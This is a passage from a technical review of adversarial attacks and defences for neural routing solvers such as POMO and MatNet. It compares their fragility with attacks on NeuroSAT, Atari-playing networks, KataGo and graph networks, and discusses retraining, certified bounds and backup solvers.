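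Geisler and colleagues tried adversarial training only on NeuroSAT, a satisfiability network, and not on a TSP solver. They trained it for ten extra epochs, perturbing 5% of the formulas, and reduced the attack budget on satisfiable formulas because stronger attacks harmed the network. Accuracy on ordinary test formulas rose slightly, from 89.1% to 89.6%, and accuracy under attack rose only from 50.0% to 54.0%. On larger formulas, ordinary accuracy rose from 81.1% to 82.7% and accuracy under attack from 39.4% to 44.4%.

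The two experiments differ in problem, network and attack, so they can't settle the dispute. They also differ in the share of perturbed training data, which is easy to vary. NeuroSAT was trained on 95% unperturbed data and gained little robustness, while POMO was trained only on attacked maps and lost some accuracy. Training POMO with several shares between these two would show how much of the accuracy loss is avoidable.

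### Giving harder maps more weight

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the gradient attack, trained their network on a mixture of clean and attacked maps in which harder maps count for more. In the version that Zhou and colleagues tested, map i in a batch has the weight

wᵢ = exp( tanh(Hᵢ) / T ) / Σⱼ exp( tanh(Hⱼ) / T ),

where Hᵢ is the map's hardness and T is a "temperature" that starts at 20 and falls steadily during training. The tanh function squeezes every hardness into the range from −1 to 1, which prevents one extreme map from dominating a batch. At T = 20, the heaviest map can count for at most about 11% more than the lightest, so the weights hardly matter at first. If T falls to 1, a map with a hardness of 0.5 counts 1.6 times as much as one with a hardness of zero.

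Zhou and colleagues trained three POMO networks in this way and kept the shortest route that any of them found. The gap was 0.135% on clean maps and 0.344% on the fixed attacked maps. Three networks trained only on attacked maps had gaps of 0.255% and 0.295%, respectively.

Both groups have the same number of networks of the same size, so capacity can't explain why one group's clean gap is little more than half the other's. But the hardness-weighted method changes both the mixture of maps and their weights, and these figures don't separate the two effects. The return of clean maps to the mixture is the likelier cause, because the weights start out almost equal.

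### Three networks that train together

When several networks solve the same map, only one of them has to find a good route. The Collaborative Neural Framework (CNF) of Zhou and colleagues takes this into account during training. It starts with three copies of a trained POMO and repeats these steps:

1. Draw 64 clean maps.
2. Attack every map separately against each copy, which gives 192 attacked maps. These are the local attacks.
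3. Attack every map once more, against whichever copy currently finds the shortest route on it. This global attack gives another 64 maps. If it takes several steps, its target can change between them.
4. Run all three copies on all 320 maps. A small network called the router takes the maps and the route lengths, and scores every pairing of a map with a copy. Each copy trains on the 64 maps for which it has the highest scores.
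5. Run the copies on the maps again, and reward the router for any reduction in the shortest of the three routes.

Suppose the copies find routes of length 7.9, 8.0 and 8.6 on one map. Shortening the third route to 8.2 gives the router no reward, because the best route is still 7.9, while shortening the first to 7.7 gives it a reward of 0.2. This encourages each copy to specialise, and giving every copy 64 maps prevents any one of them from getting most of the training.

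The copies start identical but soon diverge because each samples its own routes, which leads to different attacks. After training, one copy was best at clean maps and another at attacked maps. At test time all three solve every instance, and the router is no longer needed.

The global attack targets the strongest copy because a map that defeats only a weak copy does no harm to the group. But in the main experiments every attack had a single step, so the global attack started from the same clean map as the local ones and followed the gradient of a copy that step 2 had already attacked. Any difference between its map and the one from the local attack on that copy could come only from random choices, such as the sampled routes. Step 3 therefore mostly increased the share of the training pool that came from attacks on the strongest copy.

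The table gives the gaps on 100-city TSP maps. "Attacked" means the fixed set built against the original POMO.

| Training | Networks | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original POMO | 1 | 0.144% | 35.8% |
| Attacked maps only | 1 | 0.365% | 0.390% |
| Attacked maps only, trained independently | 3 | 0.255% | 0.295% |
| Hardness-weighted | 3 | 0.135% | 0.344% |
| TRS | 3 | 0.098% | 0.528% |
| CNF, each copy takes its hardest maps | 3 | 0.187% | 0.314% |
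| CNF with the router | 3 | 0.118% | 0.236% |

TRS is a defence from image classification that trains several networks to have different weaknesses. It has the lowest gap on clean instances in the table, but the highest gap on attacked instances of any defence. Many other image defences don't work for routing. TRADES, for example, trains a classifier to give similar outputs for a clean image and its perturbed version, which is the wrong goal for a routing solver if the perturbation has changed the best route.

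CNF has the lowest gap on attacked maps and also improves on the original POMO on clean maps. The clean-map comparison favours CNF, because its three networks try 2,400 routes per map while the original tries 800. The choice of defence also matters far less than having one. Retraining a single network cut the gap on attacked maps by 35.4 percentage points, and CNF cut it by another 0.15, or about 23 metres on a 15 km trip.

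Comparing CNF with three independently trained networks overstates the value of collaboration, because CNF's training pool includes clean maps and the independent networks were trained without them. The comparison lacks a test of three independent networks trained on a plain mixture of clean and attacked maps.

CNF was also the best of the main methods on 200-city TSP and 100-customer CVRP instances. Zhou and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the alternatives, but on clean 200-customer CVRP instances its gap was 2.031%, larger than the 1.974% for hardness-weighted training and the 1.969% for CNF without the router. They also applied CNF to MatNet, using the attack that halves connection costs. With one attempt per instance, its gaps were 0.246% on clean and 0.278% on attacked instances, slightly better than the 0.299% and 0.319% of three independently trained networks.

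### What the extra machinery contributes

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of CNF one at a time, using half as many training instances and, for this test, two attack steps. Removing either the router or the global attack worsened the results, and removing the router worsened them more. Of several ways to assign maps to copies, giving each copy its highest-scoring maps worked best. It beat both random assignment and giving each map to its highest-scoring copy, which can leave one copy with most of the training.

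Changing the training settings shows that CNF still trades accuracy on clean maps for robustness. In this shorter training, the default settings gave gaps of 0.111% on clean maps and 0.255% on attacked ones. Doubling the batch size from 64 maps to 128 changed these to 0.088% and 0.311%. A learning rate ten times lower gave 0.101% and 0.616%, and one ten times higher gave 0.183% and 0.282%. Some of these changes are as large as the differences between CNF and competing methods, so a fair comparison would require tuning every method with equal care.

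CNF took 85 hours to train, compared with 32 for the three independent networks, but the extra computing time doesn't fully explain its advantage. When Zhou and colleagues trained independent networks for roughly as long as CNF, the networks' gaps fell only to 0.246% and 0.278%. Three networks trained with CNF also did better than nine trained independently.

Generating the global attacks takes up much more of the training time than the router, which has only about 50,000 parameters. When the attack uses one step, dropping the global attacks might save many hours with little downside.

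### Better on some benchmark maps, worse on others

A solver trained only to resist one attack could still fail on real maps. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 39 maps from TSPLIB, using networks that had all been trained on 100 cities. In their results table, the column for ordinary adversarial training doesn't show whether one network or three were used.

| Map | Original POMO | Adversarial training | Hardness-weighted | CNF |
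|---|---|---|---|---|
| pr107 | 0.85% | 7.94% | 0.66% | 0.94% |
| bier127 | 12.48% | 0.27% | 0.28% | 0.47% |
| pr152 | 0.77% | 5.23% | 2.18% | 1.62% |
| pr226 | 3.86% | 11.31% | 6.34% | 5.66% |
| fl417 | 17.68% | 28.49% | 22.62% | 20.71% |
| d493 | 83.46% | 9.58% | 7.67% | 8.71% |
| p654 | 33.05% | 49.86% | 31.19% | 34.01% |
| Average of all 39 | 8.9% | 8.4% | 5.8% | 5.7% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the gap on bier127 but multiplied the gap on pr107 by nine. Both maps are close to the training size, so the number of cities can't explain the difference. Perhaps bier127 resembles the attacked maps, with most cities close together and a few far away, while pr107 has some other layout that the extra training made less familiar.

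Ordinary adversarial training made POMO worse on 25 of the 39 maps and better on 13. The average gap improved only because of d493. Without that map, the training raised the average gap from 7.0% to 8.3%.

Hardness-weighted training and CNF avoid most of this harm, although both still make POMO worse on some maps, such as pr226 and fl417. Their averages are almost the same, so CNF's router and global attacks seem to add little on these maps beyond what the simpler hardness-weighted training provides.

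Retraining a single POMO also worsened its results under milder changes of distribution. Its gap rose from 0.471% to 0.640% on maps in which a group of cities had been rotated, and from 0.238% to 0.364% on maps with an explosion hole. CNF reduced these gaps to 0.193% and 0.084%.

The results on CVRP benchmarks are more favourable. On the 23 instances with up to 501 customers, ordinary adversarial training helped on 17, and the average gap fell from 11.4% to 10.4%. With hardness-weighted training the gap was 9.6%, and with CNF it was 8.3%. Collaboration may matter more for the CVRP, where an attack can change demands as well as positions, but 23 instances are too few to be sure.

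### Training on a wider range of maps

Another approach is to widen the training data directly. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* introduces Combinatorial Optimization with Generative Sampling (COGS), which trains an Attention Model on maps from a generator. Unlike GANCO and ASP, whose generators learn from the solver's failures, COGS fixes its generator before training the solver.

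The generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress maps into short lists of numbers and reconstruct the maps from them. It learns from artificial maps whose cities lie in evenly filled clusters of different sizes. After training, it turns new random lists into new maps, including some with both tight clusters and thinly spread cities. COGS makes each generated map harder with one step of the gradient attack, then trains the solver with hardness weights.

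TSPLIB maps vary greatly in size, and larger ones generally produce larger gaps for a network trained on 50 cities. For a solver trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, the correlation between size and gap was 0.907. COGS therefore comes with a new test set, TSPLib50, of 10,000 maps, each with 50 cities drawn at random from a TSPLIB map.

On this test set, the average gap was 2.50% after training on uniform maps, 1.82% after hardness-adaptive training and 1.83% with COGS. The methods differed much more on the worst maps.

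| Training | Worst 1% | Worst 0.5% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness-adaptive | 11.1% | 13.4% | 18.7% |
| COGS | 8.7% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| COGS without the generator | 9.4% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
| COGS without the gradient step | 9.2% | 10.1% | 12.2% |

Training on uniform maps gave a gap of 33.2% on the worst 0.5% of instances, and hardness-adaptive training had already removed most of that gap. This result comes from one network, whose average gap also fell, whereas the results for POMO on TSPLIB were mixed. The attack steps were fairly small, which may be why the training did no visible harm.

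The version "without the generator" trains directly on the artificial clustered maps and achieves 50% to 70% of COGS's improvement over hardness-adaptive training. Much of the benefit therefore comes from a hand-written recipe for clustered maps, and the rest comes from the autoencoder. The gradient step contributes least, and results on the worst 0.1% of maps improve without it. However, that 0.1% is only ten maps, and several could come from the same TSPLIB layout.

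The COGS researchers looked at the TSPLib50 maps on which a hardness-adaptive solver did worst, saw large empty spaces between groups of cities, and designed clustered training maps to address this. Their solver never trained on the TSPLib50 maps used to test it, but the choice of clusters was not quite independent of them.

Two artificial test sets are harder. One draws cities in clusters from a Gaussian mixture, and the other places them all near a diagonal line. Compared with hardness-adaptive training, COGS reduced the average gap from 9.10% to 5.70% on the first and from 3.90% to 2.97% on the second. On the worst 1% of the Gaussian maps, the gap was 220% with hardness-adaptive training and 70% with COGS. An adversarially trained solver can therefore still return routes more than three times as long as necessary, even on maps that were not designed to defeat it.

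### Attacks that the solvers had not seen

Zhou and colleagues tested each defence against the type of attack used in its training. They attacked the retrained POMO with gradients and the retrained MatNet with halved connections. Neither test shows how POMO would do on maps with inserted cities or maps found by an evolutionary search. The harm on pr107 suggests that resistance to one attack need not extend to another.

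The white-box test of CNF is weaker than it could be. For a group of three networks, Zhou and colleagues built 3,000 instances by attacking each network individually, then chose 1,000 at random. An instance that defeats one network counts as a failure only if the other two also do badly on it, so an attacker with full access would target all three together. A natural test would be to run CNF's own global attack for many steps against the trained networks.

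The attack should also keep the worst instance it finds, as the attacks of Geisler and colleagues do. For every retrained POMO, the attacked gap fell below the clean gap. Including the unmodified map among the candidates would at least prevent this.

### Can anyone prove a limit on the gap?

A certified bound would be a proof that no instance within a given attack budget has a gap above a certain size. It would hold even against attacks not yet invented. Zhou and colleagues list certified robustness as future work, and no certified bound for a neural routing solver appears to have been published.

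Proving that a solver is robust would be difficult because the solver makes about 100 choices in a row, and changing one affects all those that follow. A proof for an image classifier only has to show that a single output stays the same, whereas a routing proof must also account for changes in the best route.

For small changes, a company can get a guarantee without proving anything about the network, by keeping the old route as a backup. As explained earlier, moving one customer by a distance d changes the length of any round trip by at most 2d. If the old route had length C and the best route had length L before the move, the old order now has a gap of at most

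(C − L + 4d) / (L − 2d).

If the old route is 15.1 km, the shortest possible route was 15 km and one customer moves by 100 metres, the old order is at most 0.5/14.8, or 3.4%, longer than the new shortest route. The company can compare the old order with the network's new route and drive the shorter one, so the bound holds whatever the network returns. But the bound grows with every customer who moves. If all 100 customers move by 100 metres, the route length could change by up to 20 km, which is more than the whole trip, so the bound is useless.

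For larger changes, the company could check each answer separately. No valid route can be shorter than the length given by the relaxed problem that Concorde solves at the start. If that length is 14.5 km and the network's route is 15.1 km, the route is at most 4.1% longer than the shortest possible one. This certifies only one route on one map, but it works for any solver and any attack.

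## How the fragility compares with that of other learned decision systems

A route's length is easy to calculate, so a company can compare it with a lower bound. Most other learned systems give answers that are harder to score, so their failures are harder to measure and contain. Researchers have attacked networks that classify logical formulas and networks that play Atari games or Go. The table compares these with routing networks. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program.

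| | Routing networks | NeuroSAT (logic) | Atari players | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Cities, demands or costs | Parts of the formula | The picture the network sees | The opponent's moves |
| Is there still a known right answer? | Yes, by proof or from a strong solver | Yes, by proof | Usually for tiny changes, but large ones can hide it | The best move is unknown, but people can spot the blunders |
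| What failure looks like | A longer route | A wrong verdict | A lower score | A lost game |
| Do attacks transfer? | To some other networks | Not to classical solvers, for the most part | Some work on several players | Weakly, unless a person adapts them |
| Does retraining hold up? | Yes, against the attack used in training | Only slightly | Yes for small changes, less so for larger ones | Only against old attacks |

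### Logical formulas

NeuroSAT is the closest relative of the routing networks, and Geisler and colleagues attacked it in the same paper as ConvTSP. Its input is a formula such as

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Each bracket is a clause, and each item in a clause, such as "a" or "not a", is a literal. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false makes at least one literal true in every clause. Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies this formula. NeuroSAT passes messages between clauses and literals for 26 rounds and then classifies the formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

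Geisler and colleagues allow three kinds of edit, each with a short proof that the verdict stays the same:

- If the formula is satisfiable, the attacker takes one known solution and adds or deletes literals, leaving at least one literal in each clause that the solution makes true. Deleting b from the first clause above is allowed, because a remains and is true.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker may delete literals without emptying a clause. Each deletion removes a way to satisfy a clause, so it can't make the formula satisfiable.
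- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker may also add clauses. These are extra requirements, so they can't help either.

The attack gives every possible edit a strength between 0 and 1, because an edit is either made or not and gradient ascent only works on quantities that vary smoothly. After adjusting the strengths by gradient ascent, it uses them as probabilities to draw several sets of edits and keeps the most damaging set.

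When an attack could change up to 5% of the literals, one gradient step cut NeuroSAT's accuracy on satisfiable formulas from 79% to 26%, while a single set of random edits reduced it only to 74%. Matching the full attack took an average of 9,532 random attempts, so very harmful edits are rare and the gradient helps greatly in finding them. With only 0.2% of the literals changed, or two in a formula of 1,000, NeuroSAT recognised fewer than half of the satisfiable formulas.

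NeuroSAT did much better on unsatisfiable formulas, where deleting literals fooled it in about 30% of cases. This is probably because it outputs "satisfiable" only when it has found a solution. If the formula is satisfiable, an attacker only has to stop it from finding a solution, and it will wrongly output "unsatisfiable". A routing network that misses the best solution still returns a route, which may be nearly as good.

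The attacks on the TSP show that how fragile a solver appears depends heavily on how its answers are scored. Geisler and colleagues also tested whether ConvTSP could find a route no more than 2% longer than the optimum. The attack reduced its success rate by about 10% in relative terms. A route 1.9% longer than the optimum passes this test and one 2.1% longer fails, although a driver would hardly notice the difference. DTSP, which only answers yes or no, was wrong in most of the attacked cases where such a route existed.

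The edited formulas are hard for NeuroSAT but not for solvers in general, just as the maps built against POMO are easy for LKH3. Glucose, a classical solver, needed 82% less time on unsatisfiable formulas with deleted literals than on the originals, and about the same time on edited satisfiable ones. MiniSat, another classical solver, took 41% longer on the edited satisfiable formulas, but its times varied so much that this could be chance.

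Adversarial fine-tuning raised NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 54.0%. Adding 10% more ordinary training data instead gave 49.6%, so the small gain seems to come from the attacked formulas.

### Games seen through a falsified picture

An Atari-playing network receives the screen as pixel values and picks a joystick move. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 often cut the game score by at least half. An 8-bit image has steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so rounding the picture to 8 bits would erase such a change. The attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the computer had turned the picture into numbers.

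*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) tested larger changes on ordinary and defended networks. The table gives average scores under a gradient attack. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. RADIAL and CAR are defences that train the network to keep its choices stable when the pixels change slightly.

| Game | Network | No attack | Changes up to 1/255 | Changes up to 5/255 |
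|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary | 21 | −21 | −20.8 |
| Pong | CAR | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 41,492 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 23,248 |
| RoadRunner | CAR | 49,398 | 49,456 | 15,592 |

CAR was trained against changes of up to 1/255. Its defence holds at that size in both games, but at 5/255 it loses about two-thirds of its RoadRunner score. The defended networks also scored higher than the ordinary one on clean RoadRunner screens. They had extra training, so this doesn't show that robustness itself improves play, but their performance on clean inputs didn't drop as POMO's did.

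These defences can provide guarantees that routing solvers lack. For 76% of the RoadRunner frames and 98.6% of the Pong frames, a calculation proves that no change of up to 1/255 can alter the move CAR's network would choose. Each guarantee covers only one move, but a guarantee for a route would have to cover about 100 linked choices.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such defences look strong because small pixel changes can barely alter what a picture shows. Their attack, SHIFT, uses an image generator to produce realistic frames with different content. In a driving simulator, it can remove a pedestrian from a crossing or make the car appear to have already passed the crossing. They report that SHIFT breaks all known defences and cuts players' total reward by more than 50% in various environments.

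Even a perfect driver would have no reason to brake if an attack made an occupied crossing look empty. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a proof that when an attacker chooses the worst possible observations, there may be no policy that is best in every situation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the effects of perturbations compound as a game goes on, and that strong perturbations can make the task unsolvable. Part of the lost reward is therefore due to missing information, not to a lack of skill in the network.

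The attacks on routing solvers don't have this problem, because the solver receives the true map. The routing equivalent of SHIFT would give the solver false addresses and then send the vans to the real ones.

### Opponents and missing moves

An attacker can also take part in the game. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent on neither side learns to make a trained player lose. It cut the players' win rates from 95–100% to 0–10% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II. In two driving scenarios, success rates fell from 100% to 12% and from 72% to 28%.

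The attacker in *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removes some of a player's moves, mostly in small versions of poker. It was 2.2 times as effective as removing moves at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. The attack transferred between players, and further training did not restore their performance. But losing a good move can hurt even a perfect player, so training may have had little to restore. Lu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in routing by only lowering costs, which never makes the best route longer.

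### Go

In 2020, researchers trained opponents that reliably beat simulated humanoid robots by behaving strangely. Those robots played below human level, so they might have lost because they weren't very good. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, which plays far better than any human.

Their attacker, or adversary, is a network that plays Go under the normal rules. It trains on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. It plans ahead by running KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it has no access to the network's weights.

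The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevents early passing and repeated the attack. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

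Both adversaries lose to human amateurs at Go, so KataGo's defeats come from a specific weakness. Similarly, POMO can lose to a simple insertion rule on some maps, even though it easily beats that rule on average.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary and KataGo took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

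The table shows how often adversaries won. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

| Version of the victim | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
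| Retrained, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% in December 2023 came from a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. All the other attacks in the table are variants of the ring. Training made the ring attack harder, but neither training nor changing the network's design removed the weakness.

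Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. After nine rounds, the defended KataGo beat every earlier adversary in the series. The separate adversary still beat it at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended network. Defences that worked against known versions of the ring evidently did not work against new ones, even though people find all the versions about equally easy to handle.

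The ring adversary transfers poorly without further training, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But a Go expert on the research team learned its strategy by studying its games and won over 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server. Someone could similarly study the maps on which POMO does worst, notice what they have in common and draw new ones by hand.

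### What Go suggests about defended routing solvers

Retraining looks much more successful for POMO than for KataGo, but the tests differ. Zhou and colleagues tested the retrained POMO on new instances generated by the same kind of gradient attack it had trained on. The defended KataGo also did well against attacks it had trained on, but it failed when researchers developed a new attack using between 5% and 26% as much computation as its training had used. No one appears to have attacked a retrained routing network with comparable effort. Running Fravel and colleagues' search, which uses about two million evaluations, on the retrained POMO would be a good start.

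Routing networks may also be easier to defend. A Go adversary makes many moves per game and can react to each of KataGo's replies, while a routing attacker submits a single map, which the solver receives in full before it starts.

Search also seems to be a better defence in routing than in Go. Local search removed nearly all the damage on the maps built against POMO, while KataGo still lost most of its games against the attack even with 10 million visits per move. A routing search measures the exact length of every route it tries, but KataGo's search relies on its network to evaluate positions, and the network evaluates rings of stones wrongly.

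The earlier argument that accuracy and robustness need not conflict also applies to Go, but about a year and a half of training on ring positions did not produce a player with both.

No later test of KataGo's defences appears to have been published, but work on other games in 2026 supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had suggested that training a player against a varied population of opponents might make it more robust than training it against copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried population methods on the fighting game Street Fighter. They helped, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every player more than half the time.

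Performance under ordinary conditions is also a poor guide to resistance to attack. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The experiment used only one training run per defence, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Routing solvers show the same pattern. POMO and LEHD have similar gaps on uniform maps but very different gaps on clustered maps.

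### Images and graphs

For image classifiers, Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a somewhat effective but expensive defence.

Graph networks resemble MatNet more closely, because the attacker changes individual connections. In the Cora dataset, the nodes are research papers, the edges are citations and the network predicts each paper's topic. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one attack made a defended network misclassify 34% of papers with a budget of one change, 63% with two and 72% with five. Results depend heavily on the attack and defence, and another pairing in the same benchmark reached only 26% with five changes.

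Halving 20 connections lengthened MatNet's 100-city tours by only 2%, but this doesn't mean MatNet is sturdier than the graph network that predicts papers' topics. A paper's predicted topic may depend mainly on a few nearby citations, so an attacker can concentrate on those. A tour's length depends on all 100 cities, and a mistake in one place leaves the rest of the tour intact.

### Running a second solver

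A routing user can run a second solver on the same instance and keep the shorter route. The gap of the combination is

min( gap of the network, gap of the second solver ),

and choosing between the two routes requires only their lengths. The user doesn't need to know the optimum, which solver is right or whether anyone has attacked the instance.

Suppose the best route is 15 km and the network, under attack, returns one of 20.4 km. If farthest insertion finds a route of 16.5 km, the company drives that one, and the gap falls from 36% to 10%. On an ordinary map, the network might return 15.02 km and farthest insertion 16.1 km, so the company drives the network's route. The second solver therefore never makes the route longer, whereas retraining raised POMO's gap on clean maps.

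The second solver protects against an attack only if its solution is better than the network's. A simple rule that is usually 8% above the optimum won't catch an attack that raises the network's gap to 5%. A solver as strong as LKH3 would catch it, but if there is time to run LKH3 on every instance, the network adds little. The arrangement makes the most sense when the network is used for speed and the second solver is a quick rule that limits the damage from an occasional very bad solution. Christofides's algorithm would guarantee a gap of at most 50% on any map.

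An attacker who knows about the second solver has to find instances on which both do badly. That is harder but not impossible, since Lu and colleagues' attacks worked on simple rules as well as networks. Choosing between solvers is also less useful when valid solutions are hard to find. If delivery times are strict, both solvers might fail to produce a schedule that meets them, which is as complete a failure as a classifier's wrong label.

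The company can also use the comparison between the two routes to detect changes in its instances without extra work. If the simple rule starts regularly producing better routes than the network, the instances have probably become a kind the network handles badly.

Other learned systems can't use this safeguard so easily. If two Go programs recommend different moves, neither move comes with a score that shows which is better. If two image classifiers disagree, a third can break the tie, but all three may share the same weakness. Satisfiability solvers fall in between. Anyone can check a proposed solution clause by clause, so a valid solution is enough to show that an "unsatisfiable" verdict is wrong. There is no comparably short way to check that an "unsatisfiable" verdict is right, and NeuroSAT outputs only the verdict.

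### Budgets in different units

These results can't be used to rank the systems by fragility, because the attack budgets are in different units and the losses have different baselines. The budget is a share of the literals for NeuroSAT, a change in brightness for Atari players, and computing time for attacks on KataGo. A win rate of 50% is normal between equal players, and an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, but an optimality gap of 50% is very poor for a routing solver.

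Attack budgets for different problems aren't comparable even when they are all expressed as percentages. Moving each of 100 cities by 0.2% of the square's width changes the length of any given tour by at most 0.4 times that width, or about 5% of a typical best tour, so a good route remains fairly good. The effect of changing 0.2% of a formula's literals has no such limit. Deleting a single literal can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, which is why Geisler and colleagues need rules about which deletions are allowed.

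It is fairer to compare how much more damage a guided attack does than random changes of the same size within each system. Random edits lowered NeuroSAT's accuracy by five percentage points, while one gradient step lowered it by 53. On MatNet, the trained attacker did only slightly more damage than random search. The comparison is still rough, because the random attacks on MatNet had many attempts and the one on NeuroSAT had only one. There seems to be no published random control for POMO's 35.8% gap.
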